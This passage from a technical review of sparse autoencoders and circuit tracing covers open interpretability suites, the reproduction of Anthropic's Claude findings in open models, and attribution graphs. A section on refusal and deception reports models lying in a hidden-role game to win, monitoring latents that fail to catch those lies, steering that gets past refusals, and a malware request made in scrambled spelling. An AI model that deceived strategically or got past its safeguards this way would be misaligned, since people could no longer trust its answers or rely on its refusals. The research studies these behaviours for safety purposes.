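Companies made most of these suites, which limits how independent the open research is. Google trained its SAEs on text from the same distribution as Gemma's pretraining data, and Alibaba used samples of its in-house pretraining data. Outsiders can download the SAEs, steer models with them and test them on any text, but they can't repeat the training exactly. They also depend on companies choosing to make the suites. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has since given fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

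### What a suite costs

Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma Scope took over 20 percent as much compute as training GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, so Gemma Scope took more than $6 \times 10^{22}$.

Storage was a large cost too. An activation from the 9B model has 3,584 numbers, each stored in four bytes, so eight billion activations from one place in the model fill about 100 tebibytes (a tebibyte is roughly 1.1 terabytes). The whole project used about 20 pebibytes, some 200 times as much. Rerunning the language model for every SAE would have cost more. The team calculated that keeping the activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than computing them again.

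A single SAE is much more affordable. With 131,072 latents, the team could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. At that speed, 8 billion activations take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^9}{4{,}096} \times 0.045 \text{ seconds} \approx 88{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about a day. The expense comes from doing this at three places in every layer and at several levels of sparsity, which brings the release to more than 2,000 SAEs. *Llama Scope* likewise reports that one A100, a common data-centre GPU, is enough to train an SAE for an 8B model.

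McDougall and colleagues trained an even larger collection. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a residual stream with 5,376 dimensions, so an SAE with 262,144 latents has about 2.8 billion parameters. The collection includes two SAEs of this size for the residual stream at each layer, at different sparsity levels. These alone have around 350 billion parameters in total.

One person published *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, which covers all 64 layers of a 27B model. Each SAE has 40,960 latents and was trained on 110 million tokens of programming text. By a rough count, this took less than a thousandth of Gemma Scope's compute, but the smaller training set makes rare concepts harder to capture. A concept at the frequency threshold for Anthropic's largest Claude dictionary, about 83 mentions per billion tokens, would appear about nine times in 110 million.

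The open suites also support OpenAI's finding that an auxiliary loss helps keep latents alive. Alibaba's team used the loss Gao and colleagues had designed, with the same weight of 1/32, and *Qwen-Scope* reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs. Its largest dictionaries have 128,000 latents, though, and Anthropic's worst trouble with dead latents began in dictionaries with millions.

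### Interpretable latents in greater numbers

Anthropic's fairest evidence that Claude's latents mean something was a comparison of 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI (2024) made the comparison on a much larger scale in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They built an open-source system that has a language model describe latents and then tests the descriptions. They ran it on SAEs of several sizes and designs for two open-weight models.

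In the older way of scoring a description, which Cunningham and colleagues used on Pythia, a language model predicts how active a latent is on every token. This takes a lot of compute, so Paulo's team designed tests that take less. In one of them, the language model reads the description and a mixed set of passages, then picks out the passages that activate the latent. If half of them do, guessing gives a score of 50 percent. The set includes passages without the concept, so the test penalizes overly broad descriptions, which had worried OpenAI.

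A latent is inactive on most text, so a short description of it has much less to account for than a description of a typical neuron, which is active on a great deal of text. Paulo's team allowed for this by keeping only the most active neurons on each token and setting the others to zero. Latents were still much more interpretable than neurons. This reproduces Anthropic's result on models that anyone can download, and the control makes the result stronger.

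The team also tested whether a description predicts the effect of changing a latent. Some latents that score badly on their input text have effects that can be described. Cunningham and colleagues had suspected this about the late layers of Pythia.

Smaller checks gave similar results. Lieberum and colleagues reproduce ratings from earlier work at Google DeepMind, in which people judged latents from three depths of Gemma 2 9B and found the JumpReLU, TopK and Gated designs about equally interpretable. The Fudan group judged about 10 percent of its Llama latents uninterpretable. McDougall and colleagues found that Gemma 3 1B latents tend to be easier to interpret when they are active less often.

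They also found that widening the dictionary or allowing more active latents improved reconstruction with little effect on interpretability. Gao and colleagues had found that more active latents made individual latents harder to describe with simple token patterns. The two results may be compatible, since a language model can recognise a concept that no simple token pattern captures, but they show that measured interpretability depends a good deal on the test used.

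### From ordinary text to chat

Anthropic trained its SAEs on activations of the fine-tuned Claude, using text without any chats, yet many latents still worked when Claude talked to users. Lieberum and colleagues ran a harder test of a similar idea on Gemma. They took SAEs trained on activations from the base version of Gemma 2 9B, which had learned only to predict text, and applied them to the instruction-tuned version, which has different weights.

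They had the instruction-tuned model write 1,024 replies, replaced its activations with reconstructions from SAEs trained on the base model, and measured how much worse its predictions became. They then repeated the test with SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model. The base-model SAEs did almost as little damage as these. Connor Kissane and colleagues had already reported similar transfer in other models.

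The base SAEs looked somewhat worse on explained variance than on prediction. The Gemma team guesses that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already has, and adds some new chat features that have little influence on the next token. A base SAE would then miss the new features and explain somewhat less variance, but barely harm the predictions.

This fits Anthropic's suggestion that Claude's assistant persona drew partly on something already in the model before fine-tuning. The support is indirect, because the test averages over whole replies and doesn't measure individual latents. An average over 1,024 replies could also hide a rarely active feature that fine-tuning added, which matters to safety researchers. For Google's second suite, McDougall and colleagues started from the base SAEs and continued training them on the models' own replies to real user prompts,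 so researchers can use either version.

### One concept in several languages

Anthropic's multilingual test of the Golden Gate Bridge latent used one sentence per language about one landmark.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on two open models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B and the multilingual Aya 23, and looked for latents related to grammatical number, gender and tense. Many of these latents were active across many languages. Llama 3's training text was mostly English, so a model evidently doesn't need data balanced across languages to develop shared latents.

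To test whether the shared latents carry the grammatical information, the group trained classifiers to read a grammatical property from the model's activations and removed only the multilingual latents. The classifiers' accuracy fell to near chance in many languages. The group could also change the grammar of the model's translations by editing these latents. The results reproduce, at least for grammar, Anthropic's finding that a latent responds to a concept in several languages. They go further by showing that the model's output in different languages depends on the same latents.

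In *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's team searched for latents that distinguish toxic from harmless text, examined whether different languages share them, and tested latents found with English examples on other languages. They report that SAE latents can support a toxicity classifier for several languages.

Other latents in the same suite track the language itself. In one case, the team asked a Qwen3 model a question in English, and it switched to Chinese partway through the answer. They ranked the latents by activity and found a highly active one for Chinese text. Suppressing it removed the Chinese and left the English answer intact. Raising another latent made the model continue a modern Chinese story in a classical literary style. These examples suggest that the model represents content partly separately from language, but they are two selected cases reported without a success rate.

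A failure to find a shared latent can also come from the SAE. When Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on different kinds of text, it harmed the model's predictions most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, and least on formulaic mathematics problems. They suspect the SAEs were trained on too little non-English text. A search of those SAEs for a concept in Finnish might find nothing even if Gemma represents the concept well.

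Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that a latent can be active in several languages because of a shared alphabet or borrowed words, and that latents for two languages can point in similar directions without having the same function. They recommend changing the script while keeping the content the same, for example by writing Hindi in Latin letters, and showing that an intervention has the same effect in each language. Brinkmann's group did the second. Anthropic did neither for its bridge example, but the example includes several scripts, which makes a shared alphabet an unlikely explanation.

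### Images

Most surprisingly, the bridge latent responded to photographs even though the SAE had learned only from text. Researchers have since found interpretable latents in open models that handle images, but mostly in a different way.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, trained an SAE on LLaVA-NeXT-8B, an open model that answers questions about pictures. They had a larger model of the same family describe the latents and showed that changing some of them steered the answers. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which studied CLIP and SigLIP, placed the SAE earlier, in the component that processes the picture. Changing a latent there altered what an attached language model wrote about the image.

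Both studies support the broader claim that SAEs find usable concepts in visual activations, but in both, the SAE's training data included activations from images. A latent for dogs that responds to photographs of dogs may therefore have learned them as a separate pattern. Anthropic's observation was stronger evidence that Claude represents the word and the picture along the same direction, because the SAE had not been trained on any images.

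Anyone with a suitable computer can now repeat Anthropic's test without Claude, because the 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 accept images and Google trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on text. They can choose a list of objects in advance, find a latent for each using only text, and measure how often that latent distinguishes photographs of its object from photographs of the others. This would also improve on the original test, in which Anthropic picked the images by hand. The two studies above partly reproduce the finding.

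### Refusal and deception

Anthropic found that steering could make Claude produce material it normally refuses to write. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) found latents that influence refusal in Phi-3 Mini, an open model with 3.8 billion parameters. Amplifying these latents made the model resist more attempts to trick it into harmful answers, but also made it worse at ordinary tasks.

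Deception is much harder to detect because, as Templeton and colleagues had recognised, a latent can respond to the topic of lying whether or not the model is lying.

DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested models in situations that gave them a reason to lie. One was a game with hidden roles that the model could win by deceiving the other players. All the model families they tried lied when it helped them win. In open models with public SAEs, including Gemma and Llama models, the latents whose automated labels mentioned deception were rarely active during the lies. The team steered with more than 100 deception-related latents but could not stop the lying.

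In a second test, about insider trading, patterns across many unlabelled latents did separate deceptive replies from compliant ones. So the dictionary contained at least some of the relevant information, but the labels were a poor guide to it. Automated labels come from the passages that activate a latent most strongly. For deception, those passages in ordinary text are mostly stories and articles about liars, which are unlike what a model writes when it bluffs in a game.

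Other work has found that deception latents do influence what a model says. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE. Suppressing latents associated with deception and role-play made the model claim much more often that it had experiences, and amplifying them made such claims rare. The experiment resembles Anthropic's questions to Claude about itself and is hard to interpret for the same reason. A role-play latent might change how the model talks about itself without making its answers more or less honest.

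The open studies reproduced the findings that some latents have deception-related meanings and that these latents can change some outputs. The studies do not support using such a latent as a lie detector, and Anthropic had not claimed to have built one.

Berg's group ran its experiment through Goodfire's API. Goodfire has deprecated its SAE demo and API, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The Llama 3.3 SAE can still be downloaded, so others can repeat the experiment, but they now have to run the model themselves, and its weights take up about 140 gigabytes.

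### Known and unknown entities

Researchers have also used open suites to find things before companies found them in their private models. The best example is *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), which used Gemma Scope to study why models invent facts.

The researchers collected names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked Gemma 2 for facts about each one, such as a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers then searched the dictionaries for latents that were active on known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

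Some latents worked across all four categories. The same latent would be active, for example, on an unfamiliar player and an unfamiliar song. This suggests that the model tracks whether it recognises a name, separately from what the name refers to. It also rules out the simplest alternative, that the latent represents an obscure topic.

Steering showed that the latents affect behaviour. When the group raised the latents for unknown names, the chat version of Gemma declined to answer questions about things it knew. When they raised the latents for known names, it stopped declining and made up facts about names it didn't know. They found that part of the effect came from disrupting the attention components in later layers that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer.

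The SAEs were trained on the base model, which had never learned to decline a question, yet their latents controlled refusals in the chat model. Fine-tuning had apparently repurposed an existing signal. The averages reported by Lieberum and colleagues could not show a specific case like this. It is also better evidence for the idea than the Claude study offered, because both versions of Gemma were available to compare.

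About four months later, Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, confirming a result first found in an open model with 2 or 9 billion parameters.

The study had help from Google DeepMind, which paid for the SAEs and employed two of the four authors. Ferrando and Obeso also tested the suite before its release, according to the Gemma Scope paper. But the experiment needed no private weights, and anyone can check it. Google DeepMind (2025) lists hallucination among the areas of safety research that the first suite made possible, along with finding secret knowledge in a model and training safer models.

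### Comparisons that a single large run cannot make

Anthropic and OpenAI each studied one layer of their largest model. Researchers can use a suite of autoencoders that covers every layer, several dictionary sizes and several models to see which results depend on those choices.

In Gemma 2, replacing the residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction harmed predictions more than replacing the output of an attention or MLP sublayer, even though the SAEs missed about the same share of the variance. Lieberum and colleagues explain that a sublayer adds only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output is small relative to the whole stream, while everything later in the model depends on the stream itself.

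Reconstruction error also depends on the length of the text. In Gemma 2 9B, it rose steeply over the first few tokens of a passage, and for the residual stream it then rose more slowly before levelling off. OpenAI trained its GPT-4 SAE on passages of just 64 tokens, so it might have measured a larger error on long documents.

Gemma Scope also includes dictionaries of increasing size for the same layer, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, with the other settings held constant. As the dictionary grew, most latents became active less often, as one would expect if they represent narrower concepts. The Fudan group likewise found that one broad latent in its smaller dictionary split into several narrower ones in the larger. Lieberum and colleagues cautioned that a wide SAE may use some of its extra latents for common combinations of concepts it already represents, because this improves sparsity. They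 considered it unclear whether this makes a dictionary more or less useful.

The wider dictionaries in the ladder kept a small cluster of latents that were active extremely often, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a sparse concept. McDougall and colleagues later added a penalty for frequent activity and eliminated every latent active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Because changing the training objective removes such latents, researchers should hesitate to treat them as facts about the language model.

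The second Gemma suite is the most useful for studying scale because it applies the same method, dictionary sizes and sparsity targets to five models, the largest of which has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 studies had no such matched set. A researcher could take a fixed list of concepts, such as code errors or internal conflict, and find the smallest Gemma model that has a latent for each.

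The comparison would still have flaws. Google trained the larger Gemma 3 models on more text, and the two smallest can't process images. The largest has 27 billion parameters, about one twenty-fifth as many as DeepSeek R1, so a concept missing from all five might appear in a bigger model.

R1 gives some reason to expect differences between large and small models, though these may come more from training than from size. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Goodfire, a start-up working with R1's public weights, describes it as qualitatively different from other language models and needed new methods to steer it. Steering had little effect until R1 had written its usual opening words about what the user had asked. Researchers could not have found this in the small models of 2023, because none had been trained to reason this way.

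### How long the reproductions took

The table counts the delay from May 2024, when Anthropic published the Claude study, to the first publication of the open-model study.

| Claude finding | Open-model study | Delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An SAE trained on ordinary text also works on chats | Lieberum and colleagues, Gemma 2 | 3 months | Reproduced, on average |
| Latents are more interpretable than neurons | Paulo and colleagues, two open models | 5 months | Reproduced |
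| Latents respond to images | Zhang and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT | 6 months | Partly reproduced |
| Steering can change refusals | O'Brien and colleagues, Phi-3 Mini | 6 months | Reproduced |
| One latent serves several languages | Brinkmann and colleagues, Llama 3 and Aya 23 | 8 months | Reproduced for grammar |
| Latents for deception affect honesty | DeLeeuw and colleagues, Gemma and Llama | 16 months | Partly reproduced; labelled latents failed to detect or stop lies |

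A lack of suitable models doesn't explain delays this long. Meta released Llama 3 8B, which was good enough for the study of grammar, in April 2024, a month before Anthropic's paper. Outsiders needed time to train SAEs, build tools and write up the work. They may also have needed the idea, since Anthropic's paper showed which experiments were worth trying. A company can speed up outside research by publishing early, even when that research doesn't depend on its model.

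SAEs for larger models were delayed mostly because the models' weights had not yet been released. Goodfire offered its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B in the same month that Meta released the model. Its SAE for layer 37 of DeepSeek R1 was online by April 2025, three months after R1's release, when R1 was still among the strongest models of any kind.

The reproductions cover the general claims better than the most impressive individual latents. None of the six studies in the table looked for counterparts to Claude's latents for functions that add or for errors in several programming languages. Looking for these would better test whether model size matters, because a weak model may handle grammar well and still fail to follow code.

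The open dictionaries are also much smaller. The widest in the table of suites have about a million latents, roughly the size of Anthropic's smallest for Claude. That is enough to look for the latents for secrecy, honesty and code errors that Anthropic found in that dictionary, but too few to check how well Anthropic's rule about rare concepts holds in very large dictionaries. A group could run that check on Llama 3.3 70B or DeepSeek R1 without asking permission, but it would have to pay for a training run far larger than the one-day runs that make up most of Gemma Scope.

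## Tracing computations through features, in Claude and in open models

The latents active in a model's middle layer show what information is there, but not which parts the model uses to choose its next word. Templeton and colleagues used two measurements to find the latents that mattered for a given answer from Claude 3 Sonnet. Other researchers have linked latents across layers into diagrams of the steps between prompt and answer, first in small open models and later in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

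### Attribution and ablation

Ablation means setting a latent to zero at one token and running the rest of the model to see how the output changes. It captures the latent's full effect, but every active latent at every token needs its own run. Attribution is a quicker estimate of the same effect. For a latent with value $f_i$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, it is

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g})$$

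The gradient $\mathbf{g}$ describes how the difference between two possible next tokens' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, would change if the activation moved slightly.

A weakly active latent can matter more than a strongly active one. Suppose $\mathbf{g}$ is $(0.1,\,1)$. A latent with value 1.6 and direction $(1,\,0)$ has an attribution of 0.16, while a latent with value 0.3 and direction $(-0.6,\,0.8)$ has an attribution of 0.22.

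Templeton's team gave Claude the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Claude correctly answered Sacramento, and the team measured its preference for that answer over Albany, the wrong capital it was most likely to give. The five latents with the largest ablation effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are concepts a person would use to work out the answer.

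Looking only at the most active latents would have missed most of this. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution. Across the team's case studies, attribution and ablation had a correlation of 0.8.

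These latents might have mattered for any question about Bryant, so the researchers also asked the model to name his team's biggest rival. The Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, followed by latents for rivalry and competition, while the California and Los Angeles latents now had little effect.

Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they compared the answer with other tokens, they sometimes found latents related to trivia questions or places in general. These latents may lead the model to name a city without determining which one. The example also doesn't show the order of the steps, because all five latents come from one layer and the team measured their effects on the answer but not on each other.

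### Circuits in small open models

Two months before the Claude study, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) described a way to map connections between latents. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Earlier researchers had built circuits from neurons or attention heads (the units that move information between tokens), both of which are often polysemantic. Marks and colleagues instead used SAE latents, keeping those that causally affected the behaviour they were studying, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

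The researchers also used the circuits in a procedure called SHIFT, in which a person looks through the features a classifier relies on and removes those irrelevant to its task. This made the classifier work better on new kinds of data. A separate automated system found thousands of circuits for behaviours that nobody had specified in advance. The researchers worked at universities or independently and used small open models, so developing the idea and a working method did not require a frontier model.

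### How Anthropic builds an attribution graph

Anthropic published a more ambitious method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained the method and tested it mostly on an 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

Besides attention, each transformer layer has an MLP, a set of neurons that processes each token separately. The MLP is non-linear, which makes it difficult to calculate how much one SAE latent contributes to another in a later layer. A transcoder avoids this because its sparse latents take over the MLP's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

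$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ holds the latents that read from it, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the CLT's estimate of the MLP output. The method then has seven steps:

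1. Train the CLT to match every MLP output with few active latents. Haiku's largest CLT has 30 million latents, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent.
2. Substitute the CLT for the MLPs to get a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of prompts that excluded very easy ones.
3. Correct the replacement for one particular prompt. Researchers copy the original model's attention patterns (which tokens it draws information from) and add error nodes that supply whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct.
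4. Draw a graph with the active latents, input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs as its nodes, and calculate how strongly each node affects later ones.
5. Remove the least important nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.
6. Group latents with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".
7. Change those latents in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

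The effect of a source latent $s$ on a target latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The target's input is the sum of these effects. For example, suppose a Dallas latent has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a Texas latent. It then contributes 2. If other nodes contribute 1 and the Texas latent needs 2.5 to become active, it is active with Dallas and inactive without it.

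After step 3, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is little evidence of the CLT's quality because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the error nodes contain everything the transcoder misses.

### Two-step reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a simpler version of the Kobe Bryant question: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku answers "Austin", which it could do by first identifying Texas or by using a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to promote "Austin", but the Dallas latents also promoted "Austin" directly.

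The team labelled and grouped the latents before testing them in Haiku itself.

| Change to Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas latents | The Texas latents weaken, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress the latents that promote naming a capital | Haiku gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace the Texas latents with California latents from a question about Oakland | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

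The last test is the most convincing because the prompt still mentions Dallas, but Haiku gives the capital of the state the team inserted. Some swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but needed stronger changes.

### Planning a rhyme

Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The team had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

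To test whether these latents acted as a plan, the team suppressed them and added a "green" latent from another poem, trying the change at each token. The change affected the final word only when made at the newline. The planned word also influenced the words before it. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line so that it led naturally to "habit".

In a random sample of 25 poems, the team inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and Haiku ended its line with that word in 70 percent of cases. This shows that Haiku can use an inserted plan, but not how often it plans on its own. The team found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned, or the CLT may have lacked a latent for the word.

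Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

### Comparing Haiku with a smaller model

Anthropic ran some of the same experiments on Haiku and on a smaller, 18-layer model. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the approximate size of the sum and separately works out its last digit, then combines the two. The smaller model's graph showed the same structure less clearly. Nikankin and colleagues had already found similar shortcuts by studying neurons.

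The intervention tests on addition mostly agreed with the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But when they suppressed the latents for numbers ending in 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would predict.

Haiku differed more clearly from the smaller model in how it handled languages. Lindsey's team took paragraphs with French and Chinese translations and measured how much the active latents overlapped between versions. The overlap was larger in Haiku, especially between languages with different scripts. This is some evidence that latents become less tied to one language as models improve, although differences in training data could also be a cause, as with Claude 3 Sonnet.

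### What the graphs leave out

Because the method copies attention patterns from the original model, it can't explain why the model attended to a particular token. One prompt mentions Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but not how the model found the name that had followed "Aunt" before. Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

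Error nodes are a problem when they account for much of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This matters for safety research because people trying to get past a model's safeguards often use unusual text, which a CLT reconstructs poorly.

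A more basic objection is that the replacement model might reach the same answer as the original in a different way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a graph explains the replacement model, and that it explains the original only if the replacement is faithful to it. Matching outputs cannot establish that the replacement is faithful.

Anthropic's evidence goes beyond matching the model's final output, because the CLT has to reproduce the MLP output at every layer and the intervention tests change the original model. In one set of tests, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first. However, the team usually changed several latents at once and reported the range of layers where the change worked best. The same interventions had similar effects in the corrected replacement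 and the original model one layer later, but the effects diverged considerably after many layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for broad steps, such as going from Dallas to Texas, than for exact details.

Grouping latents by hand is also slow and subjective. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for patterns in attribution graphs that distinguish sound steps in a model's written reasoning from faulty ones.

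*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) challenges the need for transcoders by arguing that circuits are already sparse when described in terms of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on their measures of interpretability and reconstruction. If neurons are good enough, though, outsiders could trace circuits in a large open model without first training a transcoder.

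### Repeating the work on open models

About two months after the Haiku papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that let outsiders use the method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built the library, *circuit-tracer*, during a fellowship at the company. It computes and displays the graphs and lets users test them by changing latents. It initially used per-layer transcoders, in which each latent contributes to only one MLP output. The Gemma transcoders came from Google's Gemma Scope project. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own implementations of the method.

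Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the early results in a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. Gemma 2 2B showed the same two-step reasoning as Haiku. When it completed "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", latents for Texas became active first, followed by latents that promote "Austin". Both models also had a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin". This mechanism can therefore be found without a frontier model or a cross-layer transcoder.

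Other graphs led to new findings. Llama 3.2 1B has latents that track where a clause ends, and it uses them to interpret ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". Goodfire used a CLT to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and found several rough rules, including an apparently useless one that favours even numbers after odd ones.

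The joint report says the behaviours found in small models are often less "exciting" than Haiku's. Its rhyme results, for example, are about models matching word endings rather than choosing a word in advance and writing a line towards it. To find a rhyme for "bent", a model appears to combine latents for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with latents for the rhyme itself.

The report also casts some doubt on the account of addition. Kantamneni and colleagues found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs show tables of digit combinations instead. A transcoder may split a smooth structure into many latents, so the tables could partly be an artifact of the transcoder.

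### Model size or transcoder quality?

The open studies used both smaller models and smaller transcoders than Anthropic's, so either could explain why planning was harder to find. Several studies from 2026 help distinguish between these two explanations.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) begins with a task that requires very little planning. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to anticipate "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". Of the five Qwen3 models the paper studies most closely, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it was needed. The two smallest always chose "a". This comparison uses only the models' answers, so transcoder quality can't explain the difference between them.

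The circuits supported the same conclusion. Latents for the planned noun raised the probability of "an", and removing them made the model worse at choosing "an". Multiplying the latents by five improved the performance of the 4B and 8B models, which suggests they had a weak version of the mechanism.

Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if it represents a later word in a way that both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. They tested models on 985 opening lines of couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, and models often identified a rhyme early, but even the largest did not write towards a planned word as Haiku did. Steering the models towards a chosen word in ordinary prose did produce some planning, and more in larger models.

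In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated Anthropic's newline test on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using open CLTs and one consumer graphics card. His changes to the latents affected the rhyme only when he made them just before the rhyming word. When he inserted a word at the newline, it nearly always became the first word of the next line and left the rhyme unchanged.

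Jacopin then repeated the test without the transcoder, replacing the model's entire residual stream at the newline, in every layer, with the one from an almost identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. A better transcoder is therefore unlikely to reveal a plan at the newline in these models. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies, not as a refutation.

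Transcoder quality still had a large effect on his other results. With the same model and rhyme sound, steering raised the probability of the chosen word to 0.9 percent with one CLT but only 0.00015 percent with another, so a failed steering test on a single transcoder is weak evidence about the model.

Larger open models show more signs of a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used linear probes to predict the rhyme from activations at the newline and at the next token. The newline's advantage grew from 0.11 in Gemma 3 1B to 0.38 in Gemma 3 27B. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, the newline had a clear advantage only in the largest model tested. But a probe can detect information the model never uses, so these results don't meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

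*What's the plan?* (2026) comes closer with a Gemma Scope SAE. In Gemma 2 9B, a latent for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the newline after the first line of a couplet, and steering at that point can change the rhyme. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar latent, but it isn't active at the newline, and steering there doesn't change the rhyme. The models are almost the same size, so size can't fully explain the difference.

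These studies suggest that planning depends partly on size and that open models are large enough to study it in. None of them found an open model composing whole lines of verse towards a planned word as clearly as Haiku does. Haiku may be better at this because of its size or training. Its CLT may also capture planned words that smaller transcoders miss, since by Jacopin's count it is 10 to 2,000 times wider than the ones he used.

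Repeating the rhyme test with a large CLT on a model such as Gemma 3 27B would help settle this, but it would take a lot of compute and storage. In a 32-layer model, a CLT has 16.5 times as many decoder directions as per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents, because each latent has a separate direction for every layer it writes to. Even for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, activations from every layer take up more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens, according to the joint report. Per-layer transcoders would need fewer resources, but they did worse than CLTs in tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The gap on GPT-2 was not dramatic.

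## Whether the features are real: random baselines, repeated runs and split concepts

People can describe many SAE latents in words, and steering with them changes what a model writes. Even when both are true of a latent, it may reflect regularities in the text, or the SAE's random starting weights, more than anything the model learned. Researchers have tested for this with controlled experiments, nearly all on small or open models.

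### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs for ordinary Pythia models with SAEs for copies with random weights. The paper is a later version of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A random transformer has learned nothing about language. If its latents score as well as a trained model's, a good score can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

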